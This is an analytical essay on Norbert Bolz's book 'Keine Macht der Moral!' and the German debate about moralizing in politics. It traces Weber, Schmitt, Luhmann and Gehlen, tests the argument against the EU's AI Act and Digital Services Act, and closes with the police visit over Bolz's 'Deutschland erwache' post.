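# Norbert Bolz's "Keine Macht der Moral!" and the case against moralizing technology politics

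## Norbert Bolz and the German debate about morality in politics

Norbert Bolz (born 1953) is a German media theorist and political commentator. In 2021 he published *Keine Macht der Moral! Politik jenseits von Gut und Böse* ("No power to morality! Politics beyond good and evil"), an essay that his publisher presents as a call to free politics from morality. Bolz objects to moralization (*Moralisierung*), which means treating a political question as a choice between good and evil, so that opponents are seen as bad people, not just as mistaken or having other interests. Germans have been arguing about this for more than fifty years, mostly using concepts that are older than the debate.

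### A media theorist's path

Bolz studied philosophy, German, English and religious studies in Mannheim, Heidelberg and Berlin. He wrote his doctorate on the aesthetics of Theodor Adorno, the best-known philosopher of the Frankfurt School, and became assistant to Jacob Taubes, who taught the philosophy of religion at the Free University of Berlin. His habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors, was on the philosophical extremists of the interwar years. The book version, *Auszug aus der entzauberten Welt*, takes the "disenchanted world" of its title from Max Weber. Taubes, who came from an old rabbinical family, had sought out the jurist Carl Schmitt despite Schmitt's Nazi past. Weber and Schmitt, whose work Bolz had known for decades, both appear in the publisher's description of the 2021 essay.

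Bolz published *Theorie der neuen Medien* ("Theory of the new media") in 1990. In the interview *In einer Welt der Simulation wird das Reale zur Obsession*, from Bolz's years as a professor in Essen, the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen treats the book as Bolz's farewell to traditional philosophy. Bolz's later books include *Das konsumistische Manifest* and a book on Luther, which the arts centre ZKM mentions in *Norbert Bolz* (2017).

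Bolz taught at the Technical University of Berlin until he retired in 2018, although his publisher mistakenly places him at the Free University. The Technical University's press release *Die menschliche Aufmerksamkeit ist die knappste Ressource* (2003) announces him as its new head of media studies from the winter semester of 2002/03, after ten years in Essen. According to the speakers' agency London Speaker Bureau, he held the chair until the summer of 2018 and had been a lecturer at the Free University from 1987 to 1992. The agency also lists him as a scientific adviser to the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business association close to the Christian Democrats. Since retiring, he has written a column for the newspaper *Die Welt*, as the online magazine Multipolar mentions in *Das ist verrückt*.

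In its 2003 announcement, TU Berlin wrote that Bolz was concerned with taking stock of the media rather than judging them morally, and that he focused on structure and questions of systems theory. He had already told Pörksen why he distrusted that sort of judgement. A critic, he argued, has to hold the world up against a norm, and then someone will ask where the norm comes from and who decides what is right. Adorno had described society as a closed system of harm, yet he needed a point outside it from which to say so. Bolz compared this to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of the swamp by his own hair, and proposed abandoning critical theory altogether.

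Pörksen pressed Bolz on the case of Tom Kummer, a freelance writer who had faked at least a dozen celebrity interviews for the magazine of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and then defended himself with media theory, asking who could say what was real. Bolz granted Kummer the theoretical point, since readers cannot tell a fake interview from a real one in which both questions and answers are prefabricated. But he insisted that in practice one had to condemn Kummer, because life together would be unbearable if people always had to expect invented reports from journalists. So Bolz thought that norms still had force, but that they rested only on convention and on what people need in order to live together. That is a respectable position, but it makes his later thesis harder to state, because if convention is enough to condemn a forger, it might also be enough to condemn a minister.

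### The essay of 2021

The publisher, Matthes & Seitz Berlin, lists the essay in English as Bolz's *No power of morals!* (2021). It has 175 pages and is volume 196 in the series Fröhliche Wissenschaft ("The Gay Science"). Both the series name and the essay's subtitle come from Nietzsche. The main title plays on *Keine Macht den Drogen* ("No power to drugs"), the slogan of a German anti-drug campaign. The publisher's autumn catalogue, *Herbst 2021* (2021), announced the essay for 12 August at 15 euros. The same catalogue advertises a book by Andreas Malm, who wants the climate movement to name its opponents clearly, and a plea for ecological socialism by the sociologist Klaus Dörre, so the publisher was not a conservative niche press.

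*Keine Macht der Moral!* follows directly on Bolz's *Die Avantgarde der Angst* (2020), an attack on the environmental movement as a religion of fear. The publisher says that the new essay gives the earlier one its "theoretical superstructure". In the 2020 book, Bolz had confined the philosophical background to a closing chapter of about thirteen pages. For the new essay, the publisher lists thinkers from Aristotle through Machiavelli, Hobbes and Rousseau to Schmitt, and places Bolz in the tradition of reason of state "from Machiavelli to Max Weber". The description does not mention the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, although its main diagnosis, that the moralization of all politics leads to the "de-differentiation" of social relations, is hard to follow without him.

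### Reason of state and Weber's two ethics

Reason of state is the doctrine that a government should act for the survival and interests of the state, even where private morality would forbid it. Niccolò Machiavelli made the classic argument for it in *The Prince*, written in 1513, though he did not use the term, which Giovanni Botero made famous with a book in 1589. Machiavelli argued that a ruler who tries to be good in everything will be ruined because so many other people are not good, so a prince who wants to keep his state must learn how not to be good, and do so when necessity requires it.

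Machiavelli compares Cesare Borgia with the Florentines. Borgia was known for cruelty, and his cruelty brought order to the Romagna. The Florentines wanted to avoid such a reputation, so they let warring factions destroy Pistoia. Machiavelli concludes that Borgia was the more merciful. This is a criticism of rulers who care more about staying blameless than about what happens to their subjects, but not of morality itself, because "more merciful" is a moral judgment, which Machiavelli reaches by counting who suffered.

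Max Weber, a founder of sociology, made this point explicit in *Politik als Beruf* ("Politics as a Vocation"), a lecture he gave to students in Munich in January 1919, during a revolution. He contrasted an ethics of conviction with an ethics of responsibility. Someone who follows an ethics of conviction acts on principle regardless of the consequences. Weber's example is a revolutionary syndicalist who is unmoved when shown that his action will strengthen the forces of reaction and leave his own class worse off. If a pure intention leads to bad results, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. Someone who follows an ethics of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of his acts, and takes account of ordinary human failings because he has no right to assume that people are good.

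Weber thought the contrast mattered more in politics than elsewhere because politics uses legitimate violence. Anyone who uses it has to accept that good ends sometimes need dubious means, and that no ethics can settle when the end justifies them. Partisans of realpolitik often leave out his next point, that the two ethics complement each other and only together make a person with a calling for politics. Weber said he was moved by the mature politician who feels responsibility for consequences with his whole soul and at some point says that he can do no other. He belongs only partly in the tradition to which the publisher assigns him, because he wanted politicians to have a harder morality than his students had and never proposed that they do without one.

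### Schmitt's enemy and Luhmann's esteem

Carl Schmitt separated politics from morality more cleanly. In *Der Begriff des Politischen* ("The Concept of the Political"), an essay of 1927 that he expanded into a book in 1932, he argued that the distinction between friend and enemy is specific to politics, as good and evil is to morality and beautiful and ugly is to aesthetics. By "enemy" he meant a public enemy, a group that one's own group might, in the extreme case, have to fight to the death. Such an enemy need not be evil or hated, and trading with him may even be profitable.

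Schmitt drew a warning from this that critics of moralization still repeat. A state that fights for its interests can make peace with a beaten enemy, but a state that claims to fight for humanity turns its opponent into an enemy of humanity and may then treat him as less than human. The warning has some force, though Schmitt's record weakens his standing as an advocate of moderation, since he joined the Nazi party in 1933 and used his legal scholarship to serve the regime. His theory also has an internal difficulty. Schmitt held that any conflict, whether religious, economic or moral, becomes political once it is strong enough to divide people into friends and enemies. On that account, a moral quarrel that splits a country is already fully political, and one cannot dismiss it as an intrusion from outside politics.

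Luhmann, who died in 1998, also separated politics from morality, but his reasoning was far less warlike. His theory of functional differentiation describes modern society as a set of separate systems, each with its own standard. Courts ask whether something is legal, scientists ask whether it is true, and the economy depends on whether somebody pays. Democratic politics is about who governs and who is in opposition. No system can substitute for another. A judge cannot make a theorem true, and being rich does not put a litigant in the right. De-differentiation is the loss of these boundaries.

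Morality has no system of its own in this picture. Luhmann defined it as communication that gives or withholds esteem (*Achtung*) for the whole person. A pianist who plays badly loses some regard as a pianist, while one whom people call a racist loses standing as someone to deal with at all. Luhmann thought moral communication tends to start quarrels and worsen existing ones because so much is at stake for those involved. The standards of the separate systems must therefore stay apart from the moral one. In his plainest example, parliament, if the government counted as good and the opposition as evil, nobody could responsibly allow an election to swap them, and democracy would be over. In *Paradigm Lost* (1990), the printed version of a prize speech, he suggested that the most urgent task of ethics might be to warn against morality.

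Luhmann, however, still saw a use for moral outrage. Each system depends on people not secretly cheating on its standard, and he expected outrage where they do, as with doping in sport. The same reasoning seems to cover a bribed minister or a rigged vote. His theory gives stronger grounds for keeping moral contempt out of the ordinary contest between parties than for keeping it out of politics altogether.

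### From Gehlen to Grau

The founding text of the German literature against too much morality is *Moral und Hypermoral*, which the sociologist and philosopher Arnold Gehlen published in 1969, in the wake of the student revolt. Gehlen set out to refute Voltaire's remark that there is only one morality, just as there is only one geometry. Karl-Siegbert Rehberg's foreword to the book (2016) describes the four kinds of ethos that Gehlen thought he had found, none of which derives from the others. The first grows out of reciprocity between people. The second comes from reactions close to instinct and includes the pursuit of well-being. The third is the ethos of the family, and the fourth belongs to institutions, above all the state.

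Trouble begins when one of these spreads beyond its original role. The instinct to protect small children, for example, also responds to pets, cuddly toys and eventually anything that moves clumsily. Gehlen explained humanitarianism in the same way, as the ethos of the extended family stretched to cover all mankind. The state, which he defined as the rationally organized self-preservation of a territory and its population, has to make demands that this ethos cannot accept. The ancient model of this conflict is Antigone, who buries her brother against the king's order, though Gehlen reminded his readers that the play is also the king's tragedy. As the family ethos expands, it undergoes what Gehlen called *Entdifferenzierung*, by which he meant that a particular morality loses its distinct character. Bolz's publisher uses the same term for the effect of moralized politics, but to describe the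 boundaries within society dissolving.

Like Weber, Gehlen gave politics its own ethic rather than placing it beyond ethics. He mixed this theory with a good deal of anger at the Federal Republic, which he despised as a powerless state where intellectuals had taken over the claim to rule. Rehberg calls the book divided, part anthropology and part polemic. Not all conservatives liked the mixture. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky, an old friend, sent Gehlen a long critical letter that ended their friendship.

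Almost half a century later, Alexander Grau's *Hypermoral* (2017) took over Gehlen's key word but dropped most of the anthropology. Grau, a philosopher and columnist for the magazine *Cicero*, claims in 128 pages that morality has become the leading ideology of a society without religion, and its substitute for religion. According to the publisher's summary, morality leaves no room for any other way of talking, so politics, business and art are reduced to moral questions, and even shopping has to be fair and sustainable. The summary calls the result a "tyranny of values", a phrase Schmitt had used as the title of an essay. Judging by his chapter titles, Grau blames individualism and mass society, whereas Gehlen had blamed an overstretched family feeling and the ambitions of intellectuals.

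By 2021, books complaining about moralizing in politics had become a genre in Germany. A passage in a book from the publisher Klett-Cotta mocks seven such titles in a row, ending with *Keine Macht der Moral!* as the bluntest. It also notes, correctly, that the genre has right-wing, green and left-wing versions. Bernd Stegemann, a dramaturge who wanted to free the left from moralizing, wrote *Die Moralfalle*, and Boris Palmer, the mayor of Tübingen and at that time a Green, wrote *Erst die Fakten, dann die Moral*. There were also replies, including one by the writer Jörg-Uwe Albig, who defends moralization as a driver of progress.

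Academic philosophers have taken up a narrower version of the problem. Neuhäuser and Seidel's *Kritik des Moralismus* asks what moralism is, and whether and why it is wrong. One of its essays examines who is entitled to reproach whom, and another examines the virtue of open-mindedness. These questions concern how to use morality well, and a person can think that Germans moralize far too much without wanting politics to be free of morality.

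## The book's argument for separating politics from morality

In its description of Bolz's essay, the publisher asks whether politics is moral and answers "not at all" on his behalf. Its reasoning can be summarized as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Politics is a battlefield of conflicting interests.
2. Good and bad are not facts in politics. At best, people negotiate them.
3. Protest movements and NGOs fight by stirring up emotion and turning political questions into moral ones, and they despise realpolitik.
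4. When people make every area of life political and all politics moral, the boundaries between those areas dissolve.
5. Politics should therefore free itself from morality.

The wording of each step in the argument comes from the publisher. Bolz's own statements on these matters date from 2020, the year before the essay, and cover some steps more fully than others.

Bolz is most explicit about protest movements. In *Die Avantgarde der Angst*, he wrote that the German environmental movement succeeds because it preaches a political theology instead of realpolitik. Ecological protesters, he argued, expect people and nature to live in harmony. Modern society always looks out of balance by that standard, so they always have a reason to protest. Bolz thinks they also cater to the guilt and sense of doom of prosperous people without a religion, and do so more convincingly than the churches. The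 account is clever, but the protesters' religious needs have no bearing on whether their complaint is true. The same account would fit a movement against a factory that really was poisoning a river.

Bolz was vaguer about interests. In July 2020 he told Alexander Wendt, in *Extreme Conformism in the Media* (2020), that the pandemic might bring "materialist distribution struggles" and open conflict between utopianists and realists. He described the utopianists as ivory-tower idealists who had so far run the public debate, and the realists as people who have to earn money, including engineers, natural scientists and entrepreneurs. Because he attributes interests only to the realists, and illusions to the utopianists, this doesn't quite describe a contest of interests.

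The closest Bolz comes, in his own words, to claiming that good and bad are not facts is a remark about fine dust. He wrote that if the readings stay too high, one can raise the "critical values", because we cannot learn from the environment where they lie. He is half right, because politicians do have to decide how much illness to accept, but doctors can first measure how many people fall ill at a given level of dust.

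The claim about dissolving boundaries rests on the publisher's description alone, which leaves open whether the essay cites Niklas Luhmann. Bolz knew Luhmann's work, having written a book about it, *Ratten im Labyrinth* (2012), and an essay in Baecker, Bolz and colleagues' *Luhmann Lektüren* that treats the dispute between Luhmann and Jürgen Habermas as a phantom debate. Luhmann's link between morality and esteem supplies the mechanism missing from the description. In Luhmann and Spaemann's *Paradigm lost*, Luhmann adds that people spell out their conditions for esteem only when a situation becomes risky. If diet becomes a political question and politics a moral one, what a man eats affects whether his neighbours respect him. If the same happens to research, people will ask whose side a finding helps before they ask whether it is true.

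A 2022 essay in the left-wing magazine Jacobin similarly describes an age of "hyper-politics", in which everything is political but the institutions of mass politics have not grown stronger. On this account, the problem is weak organization. That might explain the moral tone of protest better than Bolz does, because people without a strong party or union to bargain for them have little to use except outrage.

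### Five thinkers who do not agree

The publisher does not say what Bolz takes from each of the thinkers it lists. Their own books pull in different directions.

Aristotle tied politics to morality, a view Bolz rejects. In the *Politics*, he argued that human beings are political animals because they have speech, which lets them tell each other what is just and unjust, and that sharing such judgments makes a household or a city. He did allow for some separation, arguing that being a good citizen is usually not the same as being a good man, because a citizen's virtue depends on the constitution he lives under.

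Machiavelli went much further, and *Wie ist soziale Ordnung möglich*, an article from the German civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, explains why. People judge a prince by the outcome, he wrote, because there is no court in which to bring a case against him. He also assumed that moral distinctions take effect only inside a political order. In the story he tells in the *Discourses*, scattered people gather around the strongest among them and only then learn to tell honourable conduct from harmful conduct. If he is right, whoever founds or rescues a state protects something morality depends on. This is a decent argument for putting the state first in an emergency, but it is much weaker when applied to a minister in a settled country with working courts.

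Hobbes comes closest to the claim that good and bad are not facts. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that people call good whatever they desire and evil whatever they hate, and that the things themselves supply no common rule. Bolz told Wendt that the pandemic was bringing back "a Hobbesian understanding of the state", meaning a state that guarantees basics such as health and safety. But in Hobbes's theory the sovereign lays down the rule of good and evil, and subjects do not negotiate it. Hobbes listed the belief that every private person may judge good and evil among the diseases that kill states. His theory also depends on one good, peace, that he thought everybody had reason to accept.

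Rousseau is a natural opponent for Bolz. He wrote in *Émile* that people who treat politics and morality separately will never understand either. In *The Social Contract* he distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the sum of private interests, and he concluded that a citizen who loses a vote was mistaken about the general will. Someone who loses a contest of interests can try again next year, but the majority might easily come to despise someone who was wrong about the common good. In *Die Avantgarde der Angst*, Bolz uses Rousseau's name as a disparaging label for the innocent ignorance he finds in romantic ecology.

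Schmitt supports Bolz's conclusion that politics should be separate from morality, but undermines his premises. Schmitt complained that liberals try to turn the enemy into a business competitor and a partner in debate. He would hardly have counted negotiation over good and bad as politics. Bolz can use Schmitt's warning against wars in the name of humanity, but he cannot easily combine Schmitt's picture of politics with one in which the parties bargain and reach settlements.

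### A constructed example: the quota

The case against moralization is strongest in bargaining, as an invented example shows. Two parties must agree on a yearly quota for labour migrants. One wants 100,000 and the other wants 200,000. Each loses one point for every thousand by which the quota differs from its preferred figure, and each loses 80 points if no law passes. The first party will accept anything up to 180,000, and the second anything down to 120,000. Every figure between those limits is better for both than deadlock, and the obvious compromise is 150,000, where each loses 50 points.

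Now each party tells its voters that the other's figure is evil. A leader who then signs a compromise appears to have made a deal with evil people and will be punished for it at the next party conference. Suppose this loses each leader 40 points. The first party can no longer go above 140,000 and the second can no longer go below 160,000, so no figure is acceptable to both, even though neither has changed its mind about migration.

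With these numbers, a deal is still possible under any penalty up to 30 points, so a little moralizing does no harm. Morality can also make agreement easier. If both parties think it shameful to leave migrants and employers without any law, they lose more than 80 points from deadlock and will concede more to avoid it.

Bolz himself, at least in 2020, thought that people stop bargaining because they are afraid. Writing about the German reaction to the nuclear accident at Fukushima, he said that "catastrophe" means "I do not want to calculate", and that no risk is acceptable to a frightened person. In the example, a party that expected catastrophe from the first migrant above 100,000 would have no reason to compromise, even if it did not think its opponents wicked. So fear can prevent a bargain without any moralizing, and getting rid of the moralizing would not make the bargain possible again.

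The example makes bargaining look good because it leaves out everyone but the two parties. The migrants have no say, and neither do the patients waiting for a nurse or the tenants who will compete with the newcomers for flats. A quota of 150,000 is a fair division between the two parties but not necessarily fair to anyone else. If the parties also agreed that migrants should work for half the usual wage, the law might pass more easily, and neither party would have a self-interested reason to object. The midpoint also depends on the opening bids, so a party that wants 200,000 and is willing to bluff will ask for 300,000.

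The figures may also have moral reasons behind them. A party might want 200,000 because its members believe that a rich country owes poorer people a chance. Calling this an interest does not remove the moral conviction. *Wie viel Politik verträgt die Moral?*, another article from the same civil-liberties group, the Humanistische Union, describes moral positions as competing for cultural and political hegemony just as political ones do. That seems closer to how parties behave than a battlefield where only interests meet. Some disputes also have no midpoint, such as whether a state should execute prisoners.

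### A demand about how people ought to behave

The demand to keep morality out of politics is itself a claim about how people ought to conduct politics, so it seems to be an example of what it rules out. Techet (2021), reviewing a book by the legal philosopher Alexander Somek, makes this objection to Schmitt, who had complained that people use values as points from which to attack. Techet answers that the complaint was itself politically motivated, and that Schmitt's idea of order rested on values as much as the progressive one did, though on different ones.

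The theologian Thorsten Moos makes the point more generally in *Praktiken der Moralisierung und Entmoralisierung*. He treats moralizing and de-moralizing as practices by which a society regulates its own morality, marking things as morally relevant or irrelevant for certain people and to a certain degree. Someone who declares the migrant quota a purely economic question is de-moralizing it. Doing so dismisses objections made on grounds of conscience, and the people who raise them may well expect a reason.

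Bolz's use of Weber runs into the same difficulty, since an ethic of responsibility is still an ethic. Bolz described responsibility in Weber's sense as political judgment and "mature masculinity", the attitude of someone who knows that any decision guided by values will get him into trouble. He complained that the word has come to mean nearly the opposite, with big companies posing as citizens of the world and civil society claiming to be affected by events everywhere. But good judgment and maturity are virtues, and his complaint makes most sense if he wants the old moral concept back. Ohly (2017), in *Die Gesinnung der Verantwortungsethik*, argues that Weber's contrast between the ethics of conviction and responsibility is not an ethical distinction and rests on a category mistake. If so, Weber gives Bolz less help than he seems to, because a politician cannot use the contrast to choose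 between the two ethics.

Bolz could reply that he is only giving practical advice to people who want disputes to end in a settlement, and that advising them not to moralize needs no moral premise. The Munich sociologist Armin Nassehi provides some support for this advice. He argues that moral criticism works only where people already agree about morality, much as only a believer can sin. Calling an opponent wicked by a standard he does not share is therefore unlikely to move him.

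The difficulty is that what is prudent depends on who is acting. Bolz himself says that the environmental movement owes its success to political theology, so a prudent campaigner would keep using it. Bolz would have to argue that everyone loses when everyone moralizes, as in an arms race, where each side has a reason to arm whatever the other does. This is probably true of some quarrels, including the one over the quota. But each side would then need a reason to stop while it could still gain by continuing. Fairness would be one, but it is a moral reason. Rules with penalties would be another, and parliaments have them, since a presiding officer can call members to order for insults. Nobody has that power over a street protest or a television debate, and a government that gave it to someone would do more harm than the moralizers.

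A better reply, though it concedes something, is that Bolz may be objecting only to moralizing and not to morality itself. The contradiction then disappears, because one can hold on moral grounds that people should not despise their opponents. A liberal state shows similar restraint when it requires citizens to obey the law without asking whether they do so out of conviction, and there are good moral reasons for not asking.

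This reading also fits the premises, at least as the publisher words them, which are that protest movements and NGOs moralize and that the moralization of all politics dissolves boundaries. Only the conclusion and the title are about morality in general, and getting there from claims about moralizing requires a separate argument. For example, contempt makes bargains harder, but that is no reason to stop caring about the people those bargains hurt.

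Even the narrower rule is hard to keep. In the interview with Wendt, Bolz called a leading Social Democrat a windbag, spoke of academic opportunists, and said that some media companies were willing to "sell their souls". At least some of this is moral communication by Luhmann's definition.

### Whose interests count

If politics is a contest of interests, somebody still has to decide whose interests count and how much, which cannot be determined from the interests alone. Hendrik Wallat makes a related point about a dispute on the left in the critical-theory journal *Kritiknetz*. He calls another author's attack on left-wing moralism more than justified, but rejects that author's view that only a materialist concept of interest can ground criticism of existing conditions. One can likewise share Bolz's irritation with moralizers and still think that interests are an inadequate basis for politics.

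A follower of Hobbes might answer that interests count when the people who have them can disturb the peace. This answer needs no morality, and it explains a good deal, such as why a government will listen to lorry drivers who can block a motorway sooner than to the residents of a care home. As a guide to conduct, though, it gives the weak no claim on anyone until they cause disruption. That gives them a strong reason to start a protest movement, which Bolz is unlikely to want.

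He would do better to point to procedure. The constitution and electoral law settle who takes part, and politicians then bargain within those limits without constantly reopening the question. This is close to what Luhmann wanted for parliament, and it would keep most daily politics free of moral contempt. But somebody still has to decide whether people may vote at sixteen, or whether foreigners who have lived in a country for twenty years may vote. Appealing to interests is circular here, because the decision determines whose interests count.

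Bolz gave part of an answer in a 2020 chapter. He criticized the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Imperative of Responsibility", 1979), for overloading ethics with the largest object possible, the future of humanity. He also remarked that people now take it for granted that everyone has duties to all mankind and not merely to their own kind. Some limit is reasonable, since nobody can answer for everything to everyone. But a view about how far our duties reach is a moral view, and Bolz would have to defend it as one. He also objects that Jonas wants to restrict research without saying who decides which interests in knowledge are legitimate. People left out of a political bargain could ask Bolz much the same question about their own interests.

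## What the argument means for regulating technology and online platforms

*Die Avantgarde der Angst* has chapters called "Der Ruf nach Ethik" ("The call for ethics") and "Technikangst und Risikoaversion" ("Fear of technology and risk aversion"), but Bolz already makes his main argument about technology in the opening chapter. He argues that modern society has made itself dependent on technology and has to live with the risks of its side effects. He thinks people fear this dependence even more than they fear particular technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. In his view, everyone senses that the future depends on technologies that do not yet exist when it comes to climate change or energy supply.

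Bolz sees a latent civil war between *Macher* and *Mahner*, people who make things and people who warn about them. The makers say people can only estimate the risks of a technology by taking it up. The warners want proof in advance that people can control it. Bolz understands the precautionary principle as this demand, and says it simply reverses the burden of proof. He likes the economist Thomas Schelling's summary of the principle, which is never to do anything for the first time.

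Bolz's main objection to the precautionary principle, that it stops people from weighing one risk against another, is a good one against a strict version. A country that shuts its nuclear plants for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal instead, and a rule based only on the risk of a meltdown leaves out the deaths from smoke. But Bolz moves from a mild version to the strict one without justifying the step. He starts from the idea that missing scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction when the damage could be irreversible, and a few lines later he describes the principle as requiring innovators to prove that their products are guaranteed to be harmless. The strict version doesn't follow from the mild one, because a government can restrict a suspect chemical before all the evidence is in and still weigh the restriction's drawbacks.

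Bolz's evidence consists largely of German overreactions. He writes that after Chernobyl the world ended in Freiburg, while life went on as usual a few kilometres away in France. In 2001, two German ministers lost their jobs over ten confirmed cases of mad cow disease. These examples suggest that Germans are unusually anxious, but he gives no figures on radiation doses or illnesses, which readers would need to judge whose reaction was sensible.

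Bolz then turns from fear to ethics, complaining that Germans defend themselves against new technology with ethics councils and sustainability programmes, although "there is no ethics of technology". He calls research ethics an attempt to forbid Prometheus to fetch the fire, and borrows Gehlen's idea that an invention cannot be guilty of anything. He is right about inventions, but the company that sells one or the office that uses it can be guilty, and technology law mostly deals with companies and offices.

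Bolz was friendlier to online platforms, or at least to Twitter. In the 2020 interview with Wendt, he attributed the conformism of German newsrooms to journalists' similar socialization. He thought the United States was better off because talk radio gives many people there a chance to join in and Twitter plays a larger role. He said Germany also had plenty of nonconformist minds, but they lacked the money for a lasting platform of their own. He was enjoying a retirement in which nobody could threaten him with disciplinary action and he could send out his "missives on Twitter". So he valued Twitter because it let him bypass editors, but he did not discuss what it should do about illegal posts.

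Neither the chapter nor the interview discusses artificial intelligence or platform rules, so applying the argument to European law means drawing inferences that Bolz did not draw and might reject. His premises do suggest a test, though. If people negotiate what counts as good and bad in politics, and the trouble starts when they treat each other as wicked, then a law on a contested matter should turn the negotiated outcome into a rule that an outsider can check without judging anyone's character.

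### The AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses outright. One is social scoring, banned since February 2025. The ban covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. In the preamble, the lawmakers gave openly moral reasons for the ban, saying that such scores may exclude whole groups and violate human dignity and the values of equality and justice.

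Anyone who worries about de-differentiation, the blurring of boundaries between areas of life, ought to welcome the ban on social scoring, whatever they think of its preamble. The ban resembles what Bolz dislikes, since it makes a technology taboo and moralizes about it, but a social score is itself a moral instrument. It comes close to what Luhmann meant by esteem, a judgment of the whole person, except that a computer calculates it and an office acts on it. Suppose a city moves a man down the waiting list for a flat because he has been rude to bus drivers. The ban's clause on unrelated settings forbids this, since conduct on buses has nothing to do with housing. It is hard to think of a provision that does more to keep separate areas of life apart.

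The clause on disproportionate treatment fits the test less well. If a benefits office scores claimants by missed appointments and cuts payments to those with the lowest scores, the data and the penalty belong to the same setting, so the case depends on whether the cut is too harsh. No instrument can measure that, but judges regularly decide such questions and must give reasons that a higher court can examine. In this sense, a rule can be checkable without being technical.

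The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, exams, credit decisions and policing, look much more like engineering. A provider has to run a risk-management process, document how the system works, declare how accurate it is, and design it to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. An inspector can check whether the logs exist without holding any view on how people should live. The lawmakers' reasons were again partly moral, for instance that a hiring system may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. They also wanted to spare companies from differing national rules, which is the kind of interest Bolz expects to find in politics.

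Moral questions remain, however. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and what counts as bias is partly a choice. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 80 people in the first group would repay but only 60 in the second. A system that makes no mistakes would approve 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. To approve 70 people in each group, it would have to refuse ten people in the first who would repay and lend to ten in the second who would default. Some people think fairness means equal accuracy, and others think it means equal chances of a loan. Here a system can't avoid all mistakes and also give both groups equal chances, so the bank has to choose, and the log will record its decisions either way.

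Committees that write technical standards decide much of the detail. Bolz would recognize the procedure from his own remark about fine dust, since a committee that sets a tolerance is deciding where the critical value lies. This is a calmer way to settle a dispute than a public protest, but it can easily hide the dispute, because the borrowers do not take part and may never learn that anybody made a choice.

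Bolz's complaint about precaution partly applies to the EU's AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems bear the burden of proof, since they must show that a system meets the requirements before they put it on the market. But they do not have to prove that it is harmless. The act defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, lets providers leave risks that they can justify as acceptable, and exempts systems built solely for scientific research. This is much closer to the calculation of risk that Bolz defends than to the taboo he attacks. The timetable has also been open to negotiation. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the standards were not ready. For uses such as hiring and credit, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest.

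### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, leaves it to other EU laws and the laws of member states to define which posts are illegal. Platforms don't have to search everything their users write, but once a platform knows of an illegal post, it must act quickly or lose its protection from liability. It must also give users a way to report posts and tell them why it removed theirs. Lawmakers reasoned roughly that what is illegal offline should also be illegal online.

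A rule that requires platforms to remove illegal posts fairly easily avoids Bolz's objection to moralizing, because moderators have to judge whether a post is legal, not the character of its author. But the rule can still suppress a good deal of lawful speech. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a post is illegal. Deleting it is then four times as likely to be a mistake as leaving it up. She will still delete it if hosting an illegal post would hurt the company more than four times as much as deleting a lawful one. That may well be the case when the company could face action from regulators for leaving the post up but only one annoyed user for deleting it. The user's right to reasons and to a complaint makes deletion less attractive, though perhaps not by enough.

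The DSA adds a much wider duty for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the risks their services create for society, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, the protection of minors and "civic discourse". They must then take reasonable steps against those risks and pay independent auditors to examine the result. The lawmakers argued that services of this size shape public opinion, and that their owners usually design them to suit an advertising business, in ways that can harm society.

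An auditor can check that a company has written its assessment and tested its recommendation algorithm, but cannot check in the same way what healthy civic discourse looks like. Bolz's argument has real force on this point. Going by the interview, he thinks conformist editors have damaged German debate and that Twitter offers some relief. A campaigner against hate speech may think that posts like his do the damage. Both could cite the same words of the DSA, which does not settle who is right. Company staff, auditors and officials in Brussels therefore have to decide, and each of them will hear from people who think the other side is wicked.

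Two things limit the danger. Platforms must assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so they have to consider the risk of deleting too much. The Commission has also started with matters that are easier to prove and don't require a theory of good debate. Its first fine under the DSA, 120 million euros against X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025, was for a misleading blue tick, a poor register of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking public data. If Bolz's argument has any implication for the DSA, it is probably that there should be more enforcement of this kind and a narrower reading of "civic discourse".

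### A joke about "woke"

In January 2024 the left-wing newspaper taz put the words *Deutschland erwacht* ("Germany awakes") over an item about a possible ban on the right-wing party Alternative for Germany (AfD) and a petition against Björn Höcke, one of its leaders. Bolz commented on X that a good translation of "woke" was *Deutschland erwache!* ("Germany, awake!"). Changing one letter had turned taz's phrase into a Nazi slogan. Section 86a of the German criminal code punishes the public use of such slogans with a fine or up to three years in prison.

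Police came to Bolz's home in Berlin on 23 October 2025, twenty-one months after the post. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that day that they had raided the home and that the court had also allowed them to confiscate his devices. The Berlin justice department gave a milder account on 13 November, in its answers to 25 questions from an AfD member of the city's parliament, published as Vallendar's *Meinungsfreiheit unter Druck* (2025). It said the federal police had reported the post to the Berlin prosecutors, who suspected an offence under Section 86a and obtained a warrant from the local court in Tiergarten. Under the warrant, Bolz could avert the search by showing officers his profile and letting them photograph it. According to the department, he did so, and they searched no rooms and took no devices.

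"Raid" is therefore the wrong word, but it is still not clear why the police had to come. Multipolar quotes Bolz as telling the newspaper *Bild* that the post was plainly his and that he would never have denied it. He saw the visit as intimidation. There was a written rule about the slogan, but the department told Vallendar that Berlin has no guidelines for searches in cases about speech, and that the law does not provide for a written hearing before a search. Prosecutors decide case by case, and a judge has to approve.

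The case was a matter of criminal law and involved no platform duties. But it shows how hard the DSA's simplest duty can be to meet, because anything Section 86a forbids is also illegal content under the DSA. A moderator at X who received a complaint about the post would have faced the same question as the prosecutors, with less time and probably less legal knowledge.

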